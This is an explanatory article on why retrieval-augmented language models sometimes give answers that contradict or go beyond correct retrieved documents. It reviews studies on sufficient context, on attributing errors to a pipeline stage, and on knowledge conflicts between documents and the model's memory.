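# Unfaithful answers in retrieval-augmented language models when the retrieved documents are correct

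## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what makes an answer unfaithful

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A search step first finds documents relevant to the question, and the system adds their text, called the retrieved context, to the model's input. Companies use RAG to answer customers from their own manuals and policies, and search services use it to answer from current web pages. The model also has parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without any document. This knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

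In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model can have the right answer in its input and still write something else. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, wrote that because their system drew on Wikipedia, it would "hallucinate" less (produce fewer fluent falsehoods) and give people more control over its answers and more insight into them. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) similarly describes the responses of RAG systems as both grounded and explainable.

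### From question to answer

In an invented example, a museum posts a notice on its website: "New hours: the museum now closes at 17:00. The café still closes at 16:30." The museum used to close at 18:00, which is the time the model learned in training. A visitor asks the model when the museum closes.

Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts on similar topics get vectors that are close together. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's, and keeps the top few. Many later systems use another model to reorder these passages.

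If the notice doesn't make the shortlist, the failure is a retrieval error, because the model never received the new hours. If the notice ranks first, the system pastes it into the prompt next to the question. The context is then sufficient, which roughly means that it contains enough information to answer the question. Any error after this point is a generation error.

The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) gives the step in a single line:

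y_n ~ softmax( L(p_aug, y_<n) / τ )

Here p_aug is the augmented prompt (question plus passages), y_<n is the answer so far, and L is the model, which assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The temperature τ controls how strongly sampling favours the top-scoring token.

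The 2020 system did its sums a little differently. It ran the model on each passage separately and averaged the results, weighting each passage z by the probability that the retriever gave it for the question x:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) · Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_<i)

A variant recomputed the average at every token, so one answer could combine several passages. Current systems mostly just join the passages together, as some question-answering systems did before the term RAG existed. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) calls that early workflow nearly the same as the latest RAG, except for the type of language model at the end.

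Neither formula requires the next token to come from the passages. The passages are part of the input, which only shifts the probabilities of possible next tokens. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that RAG doesn't change the model's architecture. RAG doesn't change the parameters either, so they still encode the 18:00 from training when the model receives the notice. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), retrieval reduces the probability that the text drifts into unsupported claims.

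In a made-up example, "17:00" and "18:00" are single tokens and the only candidates. Without the notice, the model gives 18:00 a score of 4 and 17:00 a score of 1, so at a temperature of 1 the probability of 18:00 is about 95%. If the notice raises the score of 17:00 by five points, to 6, the right answer has a probability of about 88%, and roughly one visitor in eight is still told 18:00. If the notice raises it by only two points, to 3, the probability of 18:00 is still about 73%. Lowering the temperature towards zero makes the model pick the highest-scoring token every time, so it always answers correctly after the five-point increase and always wrongly after the two-point one.

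In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) score a context by how far it shifts a model's whole distribution of answers towards a chosen target, for instance when the prompt asks the model to pretend that Austria's official language is Tagalog. Looking only at the most likely answer would miss much of this shift, because that answer can stay the same while the probabilities change a lot.

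Lewis and colleagues tested how strongly retrieved documents influence a system's answers. They listed 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. With the copy from the matching date, the system named the right person 70% of the time for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the copy from the other date, accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 and 4% for 2018. The answers therefore depended heavily on the documents, and replacing the documents updated them.

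But the same paper also showed that the system used parametric knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage contained the answer. In another example, the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. One passage had most of the weight as the system began the title of a novel, but the weights evened out after the title's first token. The underlying model could complete "The Sun" to "The Sun Also Rises" with no passages. The document and the model's memory both contributed to the title, which did no harm because the memory was correct, whereas a memory of the museum's old closing time would be wrong.

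### Contradicting, embellishing and ignoring

"The museum closes at 18:00" contradicts the notice, which gives the closing time as 17:00. "The museum closes at 17:00 and is free on Sundays" embellishes the notice, which contains nothing about admission. A reader can find both faults by comparing the answer with the notice.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a checker on this kind of comparison. It splits an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a reader can check separately, and labels each one as entailed by the context, contradicted by it, or baseless. In the paper's example, a customer asks about the rules of a free trial. The answer correctly gives the 14-day length and the seven-day extension for verified new users. But it contradicts the documents on who is eligible and on whether they must verify their identity, and it adds priority email support,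 which the documents don't mention. The checker flags the whole answer if any claim is contradicted or baseless.

Contradicting and embellishing describe what an answer states, while ignoring describes how the model produced it. Suppose the visitor asks about the café, and the model replies "16:30" because it learned that time in training. The notice also gives 16:30, so it fully supports the answer, but the model would have written the same thing if the notice had been blank. A model that ignores a document can therefore agree with it or contradict it, and ignoring the notice is one way to arrive at 18:00.

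Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal influence on it. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document about Berlin. It answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from memory and then found a document to match. The output is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the output whether the citation is faithful.

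Detecting that a model ignored a document requires changing the input and comparing the answers. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a persuasion score, the amount by which a context changes the model's distribution of answers. A score of zero means that adding the context changed nothing. But if the document agrees with what the model had already learned, a score near zero is weak evidence that the model ignored it, because the answer had little room to change. Editing the document gives stronger evidence. If the café's closing time in the notice is changed to 15:45 and the model still answers 16:30, it probably wasn't using the notice the first time either.

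### Faithful is not the same as factual

An answer is faithful, or grounded, if the retrieved context supports every claim in it. It is factual if every claim is true of the world. On this definition the café answer from memory counts as faithful, even though the notice did no work, and that is a real weakness of judging by the text alone. The two properties come apart in both directions:

| | Factual | Not factual |
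|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "The museum closes at 17:00." | "The museum closes at 17:00," if the notice has a misprint and the doors really shut at 17:30. |
| **Unfaithful** | "The museum closes at 17:00, an hour earlier than it used to." (True, but the notice does not give the old time.) | "The museum closes at 18:00." |

When the documents are correct, the top right cell is empty, because claims that follow from true documents are true. Every false answer is therefore unfaithful. A true answer can also be unfaithful if it contains material that the documents lack, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong will undercount unfaithfulness.

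The original evidence for RAG measured whether its output was true, without checking whether that output came from the retrieved documents. Lewis and colleagues showed people 452 pairs of quiz clues, with one clue in each pair from RAG and the other from the same kind of model without retrieval. The judges found the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs, the other clue more factual in 7.1%, and both poor in 17.7%. They counted a clue as factual if trusted outside sources supported it, so a true clue that came entirely from the model's memory would have passed.

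Research on automatic summaries had found the same problem. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Journalists had written some of the summaries, and four systems had generated the rest. The researchers called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the article, and extrinsic if it added information that a reader could not infer from the article. One article named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a summary called him a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination. Another summary gave the year of the election as "2016", which is correct but still extrinsic because a reader could not infer it from the article.

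The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" correspond only loosely to contradicting and embellishing the source. Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the material came from. The 18:00 in the museum answer came from outside the notice, so it looks extrinsic, even though it contradicts the notice. Later usage has shifted. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something that cannot be verified from the source, which makes the same 18:00 intrinsic.

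The best of the four summarisers was faithful in 26.9% of its summaries, and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. These systems date from 2020, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. By the same standard, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained a hallucination, mostly because journalists draw on background knowledge when they write. This finding is more relevant today than the systems' rates, and the systems had trained on summaries of this kind.

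Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether adding true information that is missing from the source counts as a fault, but they favoured allowing additions that are factual and improve the summary. Yu and colleagues count every unsupported claim as a violation because, when the documents are the official record (such as the terms of a subscription plan), an auditor must be able to check each claim against them. This stricter rule seems better for measurement because it does not require a judge who knows the whole truth. A separate question is whether a model should follow a document that conflicts with what it learned. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between faithfulness and factuality.

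### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a careful definition of support. Attribution means linking a claim to the source that is supposed to support it. A statement s is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) if the system supplies some part P of a body of text along with it, and an ordinary listener would agree, at a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". The listener reads s as of a particular time, because the meaning of words like "now" depends on it.

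Replies in a conversation are often fragments, so under the full definition the judge first expands the reply into a sentence that stands alone. For example, "at five" becomes "the museum closes at 17:00". A reply that is too garbled or ambiguous to expand fails. The definition also allows ordinary inference. If a paragraph says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968, a system may state that he was 25 when the album came out.

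Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each output in their human evaluation. The annotators first decided whether they could understand the output without seeing the source, because readers who can see the source tend to forgive vague sentences. They then saw the source and answered yes or no to whether it supported all of the information in the output. They had to answer no if even a slight detail had changed.

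In the museum example, the claims of 18:00 and free Sundays fail the test. So does "an hour earlier than it used to", even though it is true. The café answer passes, even though the model produced it from memory. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging truth. They take the source as the reference and leave its quality for others to assess.

### What "confabulation" means

Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" for made-up content. In medicine, the word refers to patients filling gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive, and *Confabulation* (2024) notes that it avoids suggesting that a model perceives anything. But researchers have given it opposite technical senses. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for arbitrary wrong answers, which change with irrelevant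 details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use it for wrong answers that persist under every rephrasing they try.

The 2024 sense covers a model that gives the museum's closing time as 17:00 in one run and 18:00 in the next, while the 2026 sense covers one that always answers 18:00, however the visitor asks. From here on, "confabulate" covers both cases and means to state as fact something that the retrieved context does not support. The medical sense, which involves a gap in memory, fits RAG poorly because the notice in the prompt gives the closing time.

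## Studies that separate retrieval errors from generation errors

Researchers can tell whether a RAG system's wrong answer is a retrieval error or a generation error only by checking what text reached the model. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for about 1,450 questions in *Sufficient Context*. They sorted the questions by whether the retrieved text held enough information to answer them, then measured how often models answered incorrectly in each group.

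### When a context is sufficient

A context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is a plausible answer A′ to Q given the information in C. The definition uses only the question and the context, without a supplied answer. "Plausible" means only that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. The context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

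Suppose the question is where Bob was born. A context that gives only his mother's birthplace, New York, is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, because a reader then only has to combine these facts. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since Texas has a Paris too. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient, because it indicates that Ali's Paris is the one in France.

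A source is sufficient for a question if it supports at least one plausible answer. Entailment, which the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues checks, concerns one particular answer. The museum's notice does not entail "18:00", but it is sufficient for answering when the museum closes. An operator can therefore test for sufficiency while the system is running, without knowing the right answer.

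To choose a model for labelling many contexts as sufficient or insufficient, Joren and colleagues first labelled 115 question-and-context pairs by hand. They made the pairs difficult on purpose, often using a context that named the person in the question but didn't answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the hand labels. Checking whether the context contained the exact text of the official answer matched 80.9%. An entailment model, which was given the official answer, matched 82.6%. It was rarely wrong when it labelled a context sufficient, but it missed 27% of the sufficient ones.

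The main analysis covers three datasets. FreshQA supplied 452 questions about facts that change over time, with web pages picked by hand to support the answers. MuSiQue and HotpotQA supplied 500 questions each. Each MuSiQue question requires combining two to four facts and comes with 20 passages. For HotpotQA, whose questions draw on Wikipedia, the researchers ran a search and kept the top five passages. The judge rated the context sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only about 44% in each of the other two datasets. The MuSiQue figure is surprising because its passages come with the dataset, so a failed search can't explain the missing information. The researchers truncated each context at 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference.

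### How 2024 models did with and without enough information

A second judge model compared each answer with the official one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with sufficient context, then with insufficient context.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
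| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Sufficient context helped every model on every dataset, but the three larger models still failed to correctly answer between 11% and 33% of the questions that had sufficient context. These models date from mid-2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

A model that doesn't give the right answer may have abstained, which is a much smaller problem than confidently stating a falsehood. Wrong answers and abstentions were counted separately on the 115 hand-labelled questions. With sufficient context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong 3.2% of the time and abstained 11.1% of the time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong 14.3% of the time and almost never abstained. Gemma was wrong 25.4% of the time. With insufficient context, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 15.4%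 for GPT-4o to 40.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Adding retrieved text also made the models abstain less. Claude declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any context may raise a model's confidence. But RAG is partly meant to reduce abstention. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without documents has good reason to decline. A model that abstained on FreshQA exactly when its context was insufficient would have done so 22.6% of the time, not far above Gemini's 18.6%. The fall in abstention is a problem only to the extent that wrong answers replaced it, and judging by the 40.4% figure, they often did for Gemini.

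Joren and colleagues also found that the leading models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, and they think knowledge from training explains most of this. Some questions have only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members, so a guess can be right. Others need one fact from the context and one from memory. For example, the context might list the actresses in a film but not name the television role that the question asks about. The rate depends heavily on the questions, and it was only 8–23% on the hand-labelled set. Even so, refusing every question with insufficient context would throw away many correct answers, so the selective answering method in the same paper also uses the model's confidence.

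### Splitting the error rate

The total error rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two groups:

P(error) = P(sufficient) × P(error | sufficient) + P(insufficient) × P(error | insufficient)

Here P(error | sufficient) is the error rate among questions with sufficient context.

Suppose a hypothetical system answers 1,000 questions. The context is sufficient for 700 of them, and the model gets 10% of those wrong, or 70. It gets 40% of the other 300 wrong, or 120. About 37% of the 190 errors therefore occurred with sufficient context.

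Perfect retrieval would prevent only some of the 120 errors, because the model would still get some of the 300 questions wrong with sufficient context. At the same 10% rate, it would get 30 of them wrong, which with the other 70 errors makes 100. Even that is probably optimistic, because questions on which retrieval fails also tend to be harder to answer, for instance because the facts are spread across several documents. If the model got 20% of them wrong, 130 errors would remain.

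If some of the 300 questions have no answer in any document, their context is insufficient even though the search step missed nothing, and the only right response is to abstain. Two 2026 studies, which come closest to updating Joren and colleagues' work with newer models, show how large the group of errors on such questions can be.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) asked 35 models about entities that did not exist in the supplied documents. With 32,000 tokens of text, only seven models invented answers less than 10% of the time, even at the temperature and on the hardware that suited each model best. The lowest rate was 1.19%, for GLM 4.5. With 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that GLM-4.6's rate rose from 10.2% at a shorter length to 78.6% at a longer one, although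 Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 15.2% at 200,000.

The same paper has a score for errors made when the model "had sufficient information to answer correctly". This score differs from Joren and colleagues' similar-sounding measure because it pools questions that a document answers with questions about non-existent entities, whose context Joren and colleagues would call insufficient. It therefore doesn't give a current value for P(error | sufficient).

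### Errors in the documents, the answer key and the labels

Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong. If the museum's notice had a misprint and the model repeated it faithfully, that would therefore count as a generation error. The researchers accepted this deliberately because a running system has no answer key to check its documents against. As a result, the error rate for sufficient context includes some mistakes caused by errors in the documents.

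An answer can also be marked wrong because of a problem with the answer key. The researchers examined cases where the context was sufficient but the model's answer was marked wrong, and found that the context and the key sometimes disagreed. This can happen when two people share a name and the key describes one while the context describes the other. In other cases, the model failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic. The researchers could not determine the cause in a "substantial number" of cases. They give no counts for any of these categories, so the error rate can't be corrected for problems with the answer key.

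The marking method affects the measured error rate even more. With sufficient context on MuSiQue, the judge model marked 83.4% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses correct, but only 60.1% contained the official answer word for word. The error rate is therefore 16.6% by the first method and 39.9% by the second. An answer of "August 13, 1896" fails a literal comparison with "13 August 1896".

The judge of sufficiency also makes mistakes. On the hand-labelled set, 6.5% of the contexts it labelled sufficient were not. At that rate, about 45 of the 700 questions in the invented case above would lack sufficient context. If the model got 40% of them wrong, they would account for 18 of the 70 supposed generation errors. The real proportion may be lower, because the hand-labelled cases were unusually hard.

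These problems inflate the count of generation errors. The judge also misses some unfaithful answers, because it compares answers only with the official answer and not with the documents. Joren and colleagues measured how often models fail when the documents contain the answer, which is close to, but not the same as, how often models are unfaithful to the documents.

### Tracing an error to a stage of the pipeline

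*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) divides the steps before generation more finely, defining 16 types of error across four stages: chunking (cutting the documents into passages), retrieval, reranking and generation. The study uses Llama-3-8B as its generator.

An automatic procedure assigns the stage labels by working backwards from the answer. For each wrong answer, a language model first identifies which chunks held the needed information. If more than half of them reached the generator, the procedure labels the error as generation. If the reranker dropped one that the search had found, it labels the error as reranking. Otherwise, it checks whether the relevant chunks contain the key concepts in the question, and labels the error as chunking if too many are missing and as retrieval if not.

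The researchers ran the system on DragonBall, a set of questions about finance, law and medicine in English and Chinese, and on CLAPnq, a set of real search queries paired with Wikipedia passages. The table shows the percentage of errors that the procedure assigned to each stage. The second column covers the English questions again, after the researchers improved the system.

| | DragonBall, English | English, improved system | DragonBall, Chinese | CLAPnq |
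|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 832 | 534 | 1,284 | 1,222 |
| Chunking | 28.7% | 16.4% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Retrieval | 31.5% | 24.3% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| Reranking | 7.1% | 5.2% | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Generation | 32.7% | 53.9% | 28.8% | 76.4% |

The share of generation errors ranged from 29% to 76% with the same generator throughout. CLAPnq has no chunking errors because people had already divided its documents into self-contained passages that answer the questions.

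The improved system split the English documents at sentence boundaries and passed more chunks to the generator. This is the closest real example of the invented case. Errors from the three earlier stages fell from 560 to 246, while generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288. Some questions that had first failed for lack of information may have failed again at generation, even with the information available. The extra chunks may also have caused the model to make new errors, and the study can't separate these explanations.

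The labels are unreliable. When the researchers labelled 377 of the English errors by hand, they agreed with the procedure about the stage only 57.8% of the time. They attributed 93 errors (25%) to generation, compared with 122 (32%) for the procedure. Part of the difference arises because the researchers looked for the earliest stage that went wrong, whereas the procedure checks generation first. If a chunk is badly cut and the model also misreads it, either label is defensible.

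Leung and colleagues also conclude that hallucination is relatively rare in RAG, but this depends on a narrow use of the word. Of the 832 English errors, 34 are fabricated content and another four are over-reliance on parametric knowledge. Misinterpretation, which covers misusing or misrepresenting the retrieved text, accounts for 178 errors on DragonBall and 607 on CLAPnq, about half of the CLAPnq total. Many of these answers contradict their documents and would count as hallucinations in most other studies. Some generation errors are not unfaithful, since an incomplete answer can still be true to its source. These counts are rough because the procedure matched the human labels for error type only 40.3% of the time.

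### Counts that put more blame on the model

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, argue that hallucination comes mainly from how models use evidence. They broke 4,500 questions into about 35,000 facets, which are smaller, separately answerable questions. A retriever fetched five passages for each facet, and GPT-4o mini, Llama-3-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered each facet in three modes. In strict mode, the models had to use only the passages and decline if the passages did not clearly support an answer. In soft mode, they could also use their general knowledge. In the third mode, they received no passages.

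The researchers call relevant evidence "overridden" if strict mode failed but soft mode or the mode without passages succeeded. This happened for 28.4% of the facets from medical questions and 42.3% of those from HotpotQA. Retrieval found nothing relevant for only 7.0% of the medical facets and 5.8% of the HotpotQA facets. The researchers take this gap as proof that models ignore good evidence far more often than retrieval fails to supply it.

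The category doesn't show that, because strict mode tells the model to decline when the passages are inadequate, so a strict-mode failure may be the correct response to insufficient context. In the paper's own example, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. The retriever gave its passages high similarity scores, but all three modes behaved as expected if those passages lacked the answer: strict mode declined, and the other two correctly named Billy Vessels. The paper labels both facets of the question "overridden", and for one of them the stated reason is that the retrieved evidence was insufficient. Joren and colleagues would call that a retrieval problem that the model happened to overcome by answering from memory.

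The failure rates are another reason to doubt that this category mainly measures retrieval errors. All three models used the same facets and the same retriever, so retrieval should have failed equally often for each. But on the medical questions the rate was 20.6% for Gemini and 0.1% for Llama, and Gemini accounts for almost all of the overall 7.0%. The category must therefore largely reflect how the models respond.

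*Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025), a study from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), has a similar problem. It tested 12 versions of a RAG system on 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to the Korean finance ministry, each with an expert's reply. The versions combined three search methods, two rerankers and two generators (GPT-4o and the Korean model EXAONE-3.5). GPT-4o matched the expert's conclusion and reasoning for only 12.5–13.8% of the questions with retrieval and 10.4% without it.

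For 52–56% of the questions, depending on the search method, the top 200 results contained none of the laws the expert cited. The generator received only 20 passages. Yet when GPT-4o judged the causes of the errors, it attributed about 72% of its own errors to misinterpreting the law and about 27% to wrong retrieval.

These figures conflict because the judge was given only the question and the two replies, not the retrieved passages. It chose "incorrect retrieval" if the reply cited wrong or irrelevant law, and "incorrect interpretation" if the reply named relevant law but misapplied it. If a model named the right statute from memory and misapplied it without ever receiving its text, the judge would choose "incorrect interpretation". The 72% therefore describes how the errors appear in the replies and is weak evidence about where they came from.

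Kim and Lee also report that answers tended to be worse when the search found more of the relevant law. For correctness, this correlation was statistically significant in only two of the 12 versions, and it was based on the 200 search results, most of which the generator never read. A more reliable finding is that GPT-4o gave fewer incorrect answers when the relevant laws ranked higher among the 20 passages, which held in all six of its versions.

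### Is retrieval the main culprit?

Many engineers think a RAG model hallucinates because it wasn't given the right page, and that better search is the cure. Yue, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling for Long-Context Retrieval Augmented Generation*, write that one round of retrieval often supplies too little information. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions each require several facts, and it was right 48.4% of the time after a single search. With the same limit on input, accuracy rose to 74.6% when the model could split the question into parts and search for each. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, reports that newer systems also have retrieval problems. They often can't open the PDF behind a link they have found, which hurts them most on research questions.

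Splitting a question into parts also makes each part easier to answer, so better retrieval explains only part of the gain from repeated searching. The legal study shows that retrieval can fail for more than half of all questions, but it does not show how many errors those failures caused.

Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled questions allow a more direct test, because people checked the contexts and the results separate wrong answers from abstentions. Converting their percentages back into counts gives the following:

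| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient context (63 questions) | Wrong answers, insufficient context (52 questions) | Share with sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 21 | 30% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 16 | 18 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11 | 10 | 52% |

Most hallucinations by Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro were retrieval failures, compared with about half for the other three models. The numbers are small, and the researchers chose difficult questions. But the share varied even though all five models received the same questions and documents, so no single percentage can describe RAG in general. A high share of wrong answers with sufficient context is not a sign of a bad model. GPT-4o gave the fewest wrong answers, and half of them came with sufficient context because it gave so few without it.

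The share of errors that come from generation also depends on the search step. As retrieval improves, fewer questions have insufficient context and generation errors make up more of what remains, as they did when Leung and colleagues improved their system. In a first version built on messy documents, retrieval will probably cause most of the errors, but after a year of work on the search step, most may come from generation, even with the same model.

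Generation also contributes to the errors with insufficient context, since a model that lacks the information can decline to answer. On the 52 questions with insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 21 wrong answers and GPT-4o gave eight. Both had the same documents, so the difference comes from the models.

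## Experiments in which the document contradicts what the model remembers

Sorting errors by stage shows that models give wrong answers even when the retrieved document contains the right one, but it doesn't show why. One possible cause is parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. When the document and parametric knowledge agree, as they did on the café's closing time, researchers can't tell which of them produced the answer. They therefore create a knowledge conflict, in which the retrieved context contradicts what the model learned, and count how often the answers follow each source.

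### Setting up a conflict

In the full version of the experiment, a researcher first asks the model when the museum closes, without any documents, and records its answer of 18:00. She then changes the closing time in the notice to 15:00 and asks again with the notice in the prompt. The new answer is either the remembered time, the time in the notice, or something else. She repeats this for many questions and counts the answers of each kind.

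Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarise the counts as a memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute from the edited passage. If a model gives the original answer on 20 questions out of 100, the substitute on 60 and something else on 20, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%. But the model failed to give the substitute on 40 questions, so the ratio can be low even when the model often fails to follow the document. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* adds that a ratio near zero may only mean that the model never knew the original answer.

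### Swapping one name for another

Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a language model they had trained further to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, but didn't first ask them without a passage. They then replaced every mention of the answer in each passage with another of the same type, such as a different person or date. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered that the country fought Germany in the First World War.

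The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer on up to 20% of questions, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so on up to 75%. Many of the remaining answers matched neither the original nor the substitute. In a sample of 40 such answers, almost half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, one edited passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and the model translated it as "the oiled bird". A conflict can therefore lead a model to make up an answer that comes from neither the document nor the correct memory.

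Most of what the model remembered in this experiment came from its question-answering training. The ratio was 29.5% for questions the model had trained on, 27.1% for new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% for new questions with unfamiliar answers. On the familiar material, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

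Models also kept their old answers more often when they had been trained on poorly retrieved passages than when their training passages always contained the answer. Longpre and colleagues explain that the second kind of training conditions a model to expect the answer in the passage. If so, some failures to use correct documents result from training on poorly retrieved passages.

### Writing a false passage that hangs together

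When a name in a passage is replaced, the rest of the passage still supports the old answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage that says London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." A person might well give the same answer, assuming the passage contains a mistake.

Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They asked eight models questions without documents and had each model write the background to its answer. They discarded questions a model declined to answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer, such as Jeff Dean instead of Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. Finally, the researchers gave each model its own background text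 as evidence and dropped any question where the model's answer changed. This removed 2.3% to 16.6% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

The models mostly kept their remembered answers with name swaps but mostly followed the document with coherent passages. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA, as a percentage, for different mixtures of evidence. The column headings give the number of passages that supported the model's memory out of the total supplied.

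| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 69.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 72.9 |

GPT-4 kept its old answer less than a tenth of the time when every passage contradicted its memory, but half the time when one passage supported its memory and two contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It was stronger for questions about well-known subjects, where that share reached 80%. A museum could have the same problem if a search returned both the current notice and an old page giving 18:00.

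The bias is not uniform. When given one passage supporting each answer, ChatGPT chose the contrary answer more often than its own. Passage order also made a large difference. PaLM 2 tended to follow whichever passage came last, with a ratio of 38.6% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 72.2% when it came second.

Other work suggests that implausible edits exaggerate how often models reject documents. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) replaced random substitutes with alternative answers from datasets built on the same questions, and found a lower memorization ratio on questions with unfamiliar answers. Random swaps are still used because they are easy to make. The training set *Faithfulness-QA*, by Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), contains implausible results of such swaps, such as the actor David Soul coming from "Amritsar, Illinois".

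### When the document is right and the memory is wrong

Most documents in these experiments are false, so a model that rejects them may be giving the true answer. A high memorization ratio can therefore be a sign that the model is good at rejecting false information. *ClashEval* (2024) provides the most useful numbers on correct documents, because it separates cases where only the model's memory was right from cases where only the document was right.

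| Model | Only memory right: kept memory | Only memory right: followed document | Only document right: kept memory | Only document right: followed document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% | 88.1% |
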